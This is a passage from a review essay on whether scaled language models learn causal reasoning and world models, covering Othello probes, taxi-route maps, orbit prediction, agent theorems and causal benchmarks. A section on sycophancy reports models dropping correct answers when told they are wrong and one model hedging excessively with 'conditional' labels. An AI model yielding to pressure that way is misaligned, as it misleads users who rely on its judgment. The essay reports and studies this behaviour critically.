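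Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because developers had used so little of it. It added perhaps 1% to the cost of training o1. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4 in July 2025, judging by xAI's charts, using ten times more of it multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord concluded that the cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were nearly over and that progress from added computation would slow.

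The jump on the Remote Labor Index and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the following year, so progress as a whole didn't slow. His ratios could still be right, because they assume a fixed training method and developers keep improving theirs. He also thought pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If that contributed to the year's gains, then pretraining, which is the regression stage, deserves some of the credit.

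### Two readings of the record

Defenders of scale can claim all of this as a success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* already includes tools, document retrieval and written reasoning in the position that scaling suffices. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of method that Sutton's lesson favours, a general one that improves with computation. On this reading, developers reached the Riemann hypothesis by giving the same sort of network more computation in more forms, without building in a theory of numbers by hand.

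Critics can answer that this is a different claim from the one they attacked. The slogan of the early 2020s was about larger models and more text, and developers have since added much of what the critics said was missing. Models now learn from their own attempts, as Silver wanted, although they start from human text. Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus asks for, and it let people trust a 17-million-line argument that no one could have read in full. But Lean only checks steps, and the ideas came from Alpöge and Claude, which counts against the view that a language model needs symbolic machinery to contribute anything new.

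The critics are right that pretraining alone didn't produce these results, but that doesn't show that it couldn't have. No developer has spent the full budget of a 2026 system on pretraining alone, because adding reinforcement learning was cheaper. The record therefore supports the claim that scaling one method is inefficient much better than the claim that it must fail. The Tsinghua results also help the defenders, because if reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has, those abilities came from pretraining.

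Very little of the record concerns cause and effect. A proof involves no interventions, and a finished freelance project may require few predictions about untried actions. Epoch AI's test comes closer because changing how a model trains is an intervention, and a researcher with a limited budget has to predict which changes are worth trying. The models without prior knowledge of the answer did badly, even though they had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining and could run experiments.

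## What a text predictor can learn about causes and about the world

Researchers who can run experiments still have to decide which ones to run and what the results mean, and people learn much of this by reading. Pearl conceded that text contains causal information, but it is unclear whether a model that predicts text can learn to discover causes nobody has written about. It is also unclear whether good predictions show that a model represents the world or only that it has learned many shortcuts.

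### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) built small artificial worlds to test whether a neural network can learn to experiment by imitating an expert. Each world has five variables, A to E, connected by a randomly chosen causal graph. An expert program experiments for five turns, setting each variable once to 4 or −4 and observing the others. It then receives a goal, such as maximizing E, and picks the best intervention. The network learned to imitate records of the expert's actions and took no actions of its own during training.

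The researchers then let the network act in worlds with a causal link that was absent from its training. In all 1,277 graph structures used for training, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. For example, if each unit of D adds 1.5 to E and each unit of A adds 0.3, setting D to 4 raises E by 6, while setting A to 4 raises it by only 1.2. The network should therefore set D to 4.

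The network experimented as the expert had and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action produced the highest value of E, or changing the variable most correlated with E. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations that did not appear in its training.

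The network earned much less when it could only observe a new world without intervening, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. It also needed variety in training. It generalised less well when trained on 428 graph structures, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit.

The expert's position matters too. Unlike the expert who knew which box held the prize, this one starts out ignorant, and everything it learns comes from experiments that the record includes. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the general condition. If a learner sees the full state s and the action a, and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, then

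P(outcome | s, a) = P(outcome | s, do(a))

An ordinary predictor can learn the effects of actions from records if the records include the information that led people to act, and if there is enough data on the relevant states and actions. Web text often leaves that information out. For example, someone who writes that a new fuse fixed the radio may not mention the burnt smell that made them suspect the fuse.

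### What explanations add

Text also contains explanations, which can identify a cause when the recorded events leave it ambiguous. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these respects. In one set of training data, the rewarded object was always unique in all three, so the events couldn't show which feature determined the reward. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and when different objects later had the unique features, these networks chose the one with the unique shape. Networks trained on explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture. False explanations would presumably have influenced the networks' choices just as much.

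The researchers then gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a base model. The prompt contained four complete games in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. In the next game, the third feature mattered. Chinchilla had to choose which object to alter and how, note the results, and then pick the right object from a new set. It succeeded only when the example games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

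This is direct evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce a model able to use experiments, but the setup was favourable. The researchers tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the best. Chinchilla did noticeably worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer. Lampinen and colleagues also say they don't regard passive learning as equal to active learning, and that real causal structures are far more complex than the ones they tested.

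### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* argues that language models only repeat causal facts from their training text. One of its examples is the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a second coin lands heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. If every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter would still have many laureates.

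Nobody could tell from figures on chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates alone that wealth explains both. But a language model can read a sentence that says so, and that sentence describes the causal graph. The paper calls a causal model M₂ "meta" to another model M₁ if observing M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. The world that produces encyclopedias is meta to the world of chocolate and laureates. The researchers conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the training error.

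They distinguish this from understanding. Someone with temperature readings from many mountains could infer that altitude lowers temperature, whereas a language model can get the statement from Wikipedia. It will also get false statements from its training text, which would explain why it is only sometimes right. They conclude that we can't expect "any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

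The researchers admit that they haven't proved the conjecture. To prove it, they would need to identify what produced the causal statements in the training text and show that repeating those statements was the best way to reduce the error. They consider this close to impossible.

Some of their own results count against it. They asked models about chains of causes involving invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right without worked examples, but GPT-4 got all six. The web has no facts about quabs for GPT-4 to repeat, so it must have applied a general rule, that a cause of a cause is a cause. That rule is simple, and the prompt supplied the individual links, so GPT-4 did not have to discover any causes in data.

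Lampinen and colleagues' network is a stronger counterexample, because it discovered and used a causal link from D to E that was absent from its training data. In reply to the parrot argument, they argue that experimental results in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone reads them. The parrot account may explain many of the causal facts that models state, but it doesn't rule out that a model can learn a method for finding new ones.

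### Do models benefit from choosing their own tests?

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares people and language models on puzzles that include conjunctive rules, in which an effect needs two causes together. Seeing the results of their own tests helped people, since adults who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's did as badly as adults who only watched. Language models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests, and on conjunctive rules they lagged behind the best human explorers.

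Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim to prove that fine-tuning and prompting cannot give a model this skill at any size. In their task, a text lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Their theorem assumes that training only reweights a fixed set of features, an idealisation called the lazy regime. If two candidate answers have features with a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then

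difference in score ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With B and κ both 1, the difference is at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Descriptions of large causal graphs can differ by only a few words, so δ shrinks as graphs grow, and the model can no longer tell the right answer from the wrong one.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Training can create new features, as it does when induction heads form. The paper's own table also includes a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters that scores 92 out of 100 on the original version of the test.

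Their main example is also mistaken. It contrasts a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. They say the two are not observationally equivalent, although their appendix treats them as if they were. In both structures, V₁ and V₃ are correlated but become independent once V₂ is known. No observational data can distinguish the chain from the fork, so failing to do so isn't a defect of language models.

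Roy and Parbhoo propose an "interventional agent" instead. A language model generates possible graphs, and a separate program prompts it with questions such as "Does V₃ change if someone sets V₁?" The program updates the probability of each graph after every answer. If answers are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, one answer can move even odds between two graphs to 9 to 1, and a second answer favoring the same graph raises them to 81 to 1. This procedure raised one model's score on the original test, that of GLM-5.1, from 34.2 to 93.2.

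But the procedure involves no interventions, and the language model answers from the same text as before, so it can't supply information that would distinguish a chain from a fork. The proof that the procedure works assumes that the answers are right more than half the time, and whether they are is much of what is in dispute. The gain does show that models do much better when a program splits a hard question into easier ones and keeps track of the answers.

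They also report 86% accuracy on a new test with up to 24 variables, compared with 52% for a fine-tuned model. The correct answer to every question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

### A board inside a network

The dispute about shortcuts concerns what a network has learned when it predicts well. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that next-token prediction on sufficiently varied data may teach a model both what people do and what happens as a result. It cites experiments on the board game Othello as evidence.

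Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). After the model had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

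Memorisation doesn't explain this. The researchers trained another network without any games that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, which is a second, smaller network. The probe receives the numbers the main network computes after a series of moves and learns to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. It misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 25% or more when the main network was untrained.

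A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The network's list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with the 2.68 it would have contained if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

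*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a bird that overhears games of Othello and calls out legal moves. If you then found seeds arranged like the current board, you would conclude that the bird was tracking the game. Li and colleagues' second experiment is like moving a seed and hearing the bird call out different moves.

Later work found the board easier to read than first thought. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a simple weighted sum is enough if the probe classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such a probe works even on a network with one layer, so having a readable board may be a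 fairly easy test to pass.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether everything a network predicts fits a single consistent world, which is a stricter test than whether a position can be read from the network.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" first proves a limited version of Sutskever's argument about the detective novel. In a world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model that always identifies exactly which next steps are legal has recovered all the states and rules. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered almost none of that structure. For example, consider a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Because the columns are rarely full, a program that picks a column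 at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

For the main experiment, they used records of taxi rides in Manhattan. They turned routes into lists of directions and trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. They then measured two things that a network with a coherent map should get right:

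- **Compression:** if two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations from both. The score is the share of cases in which it does.
- **Distinction:** if two routes reach different places, some continuations will be possible from one and impossible from the other. The score used here is the share of these that the network recognises.

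They trained networks on three kinds of route: the shortest path between two points, the shortest path after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a random walk.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
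| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks look excellent in the first two columns, which resemble the Othello tests. (The figures for legal turns are rounded.) The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But the next two columns show that the first two networks had no coherent map, and that the third often treated one place as two.

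The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct directions. The map drawn from those was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The last column is the most relevant to cause and effect. A detour intervenes by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network must then infer where the new turn leads. Shortest paths don't include wandering off and recovering, so the first two sets of data contain few examples of this. In a random walk, the turns are chosen by chance, much as treatments are assigned in a randomised trial.

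The third network also trained on more routes, 91 million compared with 2.9 million for the first. But the second trained on 31 million routes and had the same larger architecture as the third, and it handled detours no better than the first. So the kind of data probably matters more than the amount.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games, which had far fewer games to learn from, failed immediately. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time.

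Some of the taxi results may depend on the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while widening the layers hardly helped. More layers aren't a complete fix, because the network behind the impossible map already had 48.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force proportional to the product of two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also predicts what would happen if the masses or distances were different. If the sun were twice as heavy, a planet circling it at the same distance would complete an orbit in 29% less time.

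In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn the Newtonian forces behind them. They trained the network on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to output the force on a planet at each point.

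A small dataset is compatible with many rules, so the rule a network learns from it is evidence of the network's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rules it tends to learn. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to predict forces accurately, but the network tested predicted them poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

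They used a similar method for Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to different positions. The networks they tested tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a network uses the board to predict moves, because the network may still not use the board when it learns a different task.

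The test of forces may be slightly unfair. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so representing that mass would do little to help a network predict paths, even though the force depends on it. Acceleration might have been a better target. But the force predictions were also poor along a single planet's orbit, where the mass never changes.

This is only weak evidence about language models, which are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. It is better evidence against the idea that accurate prediction requires a network to learn the underlying law. Kepler's rules already predict these orbits almost perfectly, so learning the law behind them would have improved the network's predictions very little. The argument that prediction requires understanding works only if the training data include cases where the shallower rule fails.

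### When good behaviour requires a model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent always makes the best choice, the model is exact.

In the coin models from Pearl's argument, an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 after someone sets X to 1. The probability is 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in models B and C. If someone also forces Y to be 0 with probability q, the probability that Y is 1 in model A becomes 0.9 × (1 − q), so the agent should bet on 1 until q reaches about 0.44. In models B and C, it should switch to betting on 0 as soon as q is above zero. Anyone who varies q and watches for the switch can work out what probability the agent is relying on. With enough different changes, they can recover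 the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects the payoff directly, without first changing other variables that matter to it.
- No single policy is best under every change.
- The agent's policy can depend on what has changed, so it needs that information.
- The changes include interventions on all the relevant variables, and random mixtures of interventions.

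Like the causal hierarchy theorem, the result holds for almost all causal models. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and others, drops the first assumption and considers agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose an agent can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, and is given a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can pull the left lever and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or pull the right lever and then have it open more than k times. As k increases, a competent agent will switch from the right lever to the left when k is about 70, which reveals the probability it is relying on.

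According to the theorem, anyone can extract such a model of the environment from the choices of an agent good enough at these goals. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the agent's success rate and with roughly the square root of the number of steps in the goals. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other, and the agent must see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But an agent that is good only at one-step goals need not have such a model.

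The agent's choices contain the information, however the network stores it. Neither theorem requires the network to store a model in a form that a researcher could find with a probe.

### How each side uses the theorems

Defenders of scale can use these results to answer the objection that a system trained by prediction has no model of the world. If the system handles enough new situations well, it must have one, even if nobody built it in. The dispute is then about how the system behaves, which is easier to test than whether it understands.

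Critics can use the same implication to argue that an agent without a causal model will fail under some of the changes. Passive records don't determine the causal model, so a system trained only on them can't be reliable under every change unless it has the right assumptions or can experiment. The theorems describe what a successful agent must have learned, but they don't show that next-token prediction will produce such an agent.

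*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and argues that research on language-model agents has focused too much on choosing actions. Its developers therefore train a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* says that training on records of interaction can improve what a model learns from ordinary text about the consequences of actions.

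The taxi networks are consistent with both arguments. Those trained on shortest paths gave excellent directions until something changed, so the theorems don't imply that they had a map, and tests showed that they didn't. The network trained on random walks handled most detours and could tell places apart, but its map was still faulty. When 75% of its turns were random detours, only 74% of its routes were valid. Web text contains some of both kinds of data, because people often leave out their reasons for acting but also describe wrong turns and how they recovered.

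## How models score on causal reasoning tests, and whether size helps

The theorems about successful agents don't establish whether any actual language model is one. Researchers test this by asking models causal questions and scoring the answers. Most of these questions concern causes described in ordinary text. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that researchers have studied interventions and counterfactuals less, because few tests of them exist.

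### Five kinds of question

The easiest causal reasoning questions draw on common knowledge, such as "Which causes the other, altitude or temperature?" Anyone who has read about mountains can answer it.

In the second kind, the variables have no meaning, so common knowledge doesn't help. Suppose A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, A and B are independent, and nothing outside these three affects them. Then A must cause C, because if C influenced A, A would also vary with B, whichever way the influence between B and C ran. This conclusion wouldn't follow if the correlations fit both a chain and a fork, as they do in Roy and Parbhoo's example. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Corr2Cause, a collection of more than 200,000 such problems.

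The third kind of test requires calculating the effect of an intervention. In a made-up example, half the people in an office are tired. Tired people make a mistake on 60% of days when they drink coffee and 80% of days when they don't. For rested people, the figures are 10% and 20%. Nine in ten tired people drink coffee, but only one in ten rested people do. Would giving everyone coffee reduce mistakes? Coffee drinkers make more mistakes than the others (55% against 26%), because most of them are tired. But Pearl's adjustment formula gives a mistake rate of 35% if everyone drinks coffee and 50% if nobody does, so giving everyone coffee would reduce mistakes. CLadder, the best-known test of this kind, has yes-or-no questions from all three levels of Pearl's ladder. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a program calculates each CLadder answer from a causal graph and then turns the problem into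 words using templates.

Counterfactual questions are the fourth kind. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, pose them as computer code. One of their programs works like this, where r is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8:

- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, return x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
- Otherwise, return r − x.

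Suppose the program returned −4 when x was 10. What would it have returned if x had been 20? To answer, the model has to work backwards to find that r was 6, change x to 20, and run the program again to get 120. If the question includes the value of r, the model only has to do the intervention.

The fifth kind of test requires a model to find a hidden mechanism by acting. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model designs drones by deciding how much to protect each of seven parts, and it sees damage only on the drones that return. In some versions, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have broken antennas. A model that responds by adding protection to the antenna will lose more drones.

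### Familiar causes and unfamiliar ones

Early results were excellent on the first kind of question and poor on the second and third. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported the GPT-4 scores that Wu and Yu later cited against Pearl, including the 97% on pairs of familiar variables. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) says that early models scored close to chance on Corr2Cause. On CLadder, they did only slightly better than chance.

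The causal parrots argument predicts this pattern, since the web contains explanations of why mountains are cold but no facts about A, B and C. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea with questions about ordinary events too recent to be in the training data. They had GPT-3.5 write multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data of all four models they tested had been collected.

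| Test | Date of the source text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68% | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| News, easy version | 2024 | 62% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| News, hard version | 2024 | 57% | 65% | 67% | 69% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data. Their comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, because the tests differ in more than age. The hard version deliberately includes misleading false causes generated by GPT-3.5, and some of GPT-3.5's "correct" answers may be wrong. A fairer test would use the same kind of question, written in the same way, about news from before and after each model's cut-off date.

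Chi and colleagues' statistical check that the news questions were new to the models is also doubtful. It measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words in a text, which is usually higher for text the model was trained on. The models assigned higher probabilities to these words in the news questions than in the old ones. That would normally suggest the models had seen the news questions before, but Chi and colleagues read it as a sign that the questions were new. The publication dates are better evidence that they were.

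No comparison in the study changes only model size. But Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, and the newer model scored 8 to 19 points higher on these four tests. Meta trained it on far more text and made other changes too, so something other than size produced most of that gain.

### High scores on formal questions

Models that write out long chains of reasoning now do well on CLadder. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% on 100 CLadder questions, OpenAI's o1 89.0% and o3-mini 92.2%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's question-generating program and found that current reasoning models regularly score over 90%.

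They then showed that such a score requires little causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on surface features of the questions such as the wording and the numbers, and it scored 87%. Many questions about interventions state the rate of an outcome with and without a treatment, and comparing the two rates almost always gives the right answer. In the coffee example, someone using the same shortcut would compare 55% with 26% and conclude that coffee causes mistakes.

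Language models can learn these patterns from examples. Four models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 52% to 64% at first, above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions, and above 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which suggests that they were learning something simple. CLadder has been public since 2023 and has been widely copied online, so newer models may have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

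Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing numbers needed for the calculation lowered the scores further, but they stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers infer that the models are probably using patterns learned from CLadder.

That inference is plausible but goes a little too far, because good guesses on damaged questions don't show that a model also guesses when the question is complete. If a question gives a 90% recovery rate with a drug and omits the rate without it, guessing that the missing rate is lower is sensible, even for someone who has never seen CLadder. Deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong, which is a stronger sign of shallow reasoning.

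Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate set of formal counterfactual questions. Every leading model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. The models' scores are strangely close together, and a model that gave the same answer every time would also score about 50% if "yes" and "no" are equally common. We would need to see the individual answers before blaming the models' reasoning.

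A high score on Corr2Cause may also mean little. *Structured Thinking Matters* reports that RoBERTa-Large, a tiny model by today's standards, reached 95 out of 100 after training on Corr2Cause examples. GLM-5.1, a much larger recent model, scored only 34.2 unaided in Roy and Parbhoo's experiment. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of valid claims a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are right. A model therefore can't do well by rejecting every claim, as some early models did.

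*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for memorisation that doesn't require an answer key. A model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and then answers a third time with the change undone. The first and third answers should match. On a set of school mathematics problems, most of the small models tested were right more often than they were consistent, which suggests that they had memorised some answers. On short programs, the models were generally consistent more often than they were right. But a model can pass this test by repeating its first answer, so consistency doesn't prove causal reasoning either.

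### What happens when only the size changes

Vashishtha and colleagues come closest to a clean test of size. They gave their code questions to five models from the Qwen2.5 family, which share a developer and a broadly similar design and training. Some questions have several possible answers, and the table shows how often a model gave exactly the right set:

| Model | Simple branches | Nested branches | Three hidden numbers | While-loops |
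|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5% | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12% | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 17% | 30% | 35% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 20% | 33% | 37% | 9% |
| QwQ, 32 billion, trained to reason at length | 55% | 73% | 41% | 59% |

Larger models did better on every kind of program, but making the model 48 times as large raised the score on simple branches by only 15 points. QwQ, which Qwen's developers built from their 32-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning, beat the ordinary model of the same size by 38 points.

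Size also seemed to improve models' arithmetic more than their method. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate each written solution from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the three steps of a counterfactual, and separately on whether it calculated correctly. Ratings for calculation rose with size, but the 7-billion-parameter model got higher ratings than the 32-billion one for following the steps on three of the four kinds of program. Weaker models often tried every possible value of r or assumed one. These ratings come from another model, so they are weaker evidence than the scores.

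This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because all five Qwen2.5 models were later trained to follow instructions, and that training may not have affected each size equally.

The same researchers then trained the smaller models on questions with simple branches. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14% to 68% on simple branches and from 3% to 8% on while-loops, which were not in its training. Training it to copy a stronger model's solutions raised its score to 59% on simple branches but lowered it to 2% on while-loops. In the Tsinghua experiments, however, copying a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve more than reinforcement learning did, so neither method is always better.

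In the paper's results, reasoning models get less than half of the counterfactual questions right only when the programs have three hidden numbers. On the other three kinds of program, o4-mini scored between 74% and 90%. The paper's text describes the low score as if it applied to all the counterfactual questions. The main remaining difficulty for reasoning models is working backwards to several unknowns at once.

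In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) increased the amount of causal training data instead. A language model writes a small causal simulator as a program, then adds one variable at a time, while another program checks that the simulator still runs. Running the simulator gives the correct answer to any question about interventions or counterfactuals. The researchers had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempt such questions, kept its correct solutions and trained it on them, moving from two-variable simulators to eight-variable ones.

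| Model | Invented variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, before training | 15% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, after training | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, untrained | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, untrained | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

The training data contained only invented variables, so some of what the model learned carried over to medicine. These scores are low partly because a model usually has to predict every variable in the system, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

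Astorga and colleagues say that these comparisons between models aren't matched for computation. But they also ran a controlled experiment that kept the model and training method fixed and varied the number of questions of each type per simulator from 5 to 135. Accuracy rose across the whole range, with no sign of levelling off. This is evidence that scaling helps, although the data was checked and purpose-made rather than taken from the web. With the total fixed at 64,800 questions, training on steadily harder questions worked better than training on only easy or only hard ones.

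In both studies the model receives the rules of the system and has to apply them. CLadder has the same limitation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder's questions supply the graph and the numbers, so they don't test whether a model can recognize when the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

### When the right answer is "it depends"

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) includes questions that the evidence can't settle. In one, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the question is whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed it. The correct label is "conditional", because the story doesn't rule out another cause. The other labels are "valid" and "invalid".

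On the 100 counterfactual questions, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while the newer GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. Chang calls this a "scaling paradox" and attributes it to GPT-5.2 answering "conditional" 92% of the time. When a second program made the model redo answers that didn't follow from its own reasoning, it used that label less and its results improved. This suggests that part of the problem was excessive hedging, not a lack of causal knowledge.

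The paper's other figures make the result hard to interpret. One table attributes only 15% of GPT-5.2's results to excessive hedging and shows the model 12 points behind GPT-4 Turbo overall, not 55. Another describes its failure as accepting invalid claims, which is the opposite of hedging. The study also can't show an effect of scale, because the two models differ in training as well as age, and OpenAI has not published the size of either.

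The newer model, GPT-5.2, did better on another part of the same test. After each answer about an intervention, the researchers told the model they suspected it was wrong and asked it to think again, whether or not it had been right. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 61.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%.

Most counterfactual tests score only the final answer, as *The Illusion of What If* (2026) notes, so they can't distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that reasons well but picks the wrong label. They also can't detect when a model gives a bad explanation for a right answer.

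### Finding the cause by experiment

The drone game makes memorised answers less useful because the mechanism is hidden and the agent has to collect its own evidence. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, kept 68.0% of its drones alive across 14 versions of the game. The best possible rate averages about 82%, and designs chosen at random achieved 52%, so the best model closed roughly half the gap between them. The weakest models did no better than simple rules such as protecting every part equally.

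The comparison covers different companies' products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. It does include one model, GPT-5.5, at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at the high setting and 65.4% at the highest. These differences are smaller than the variation in a single model's results between versions of the game, so extra reasoning brought no reliable gain. When the historical records included lost drones as well as survivors, the models' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, which shows how much the survivor-only records had lowered their scores.

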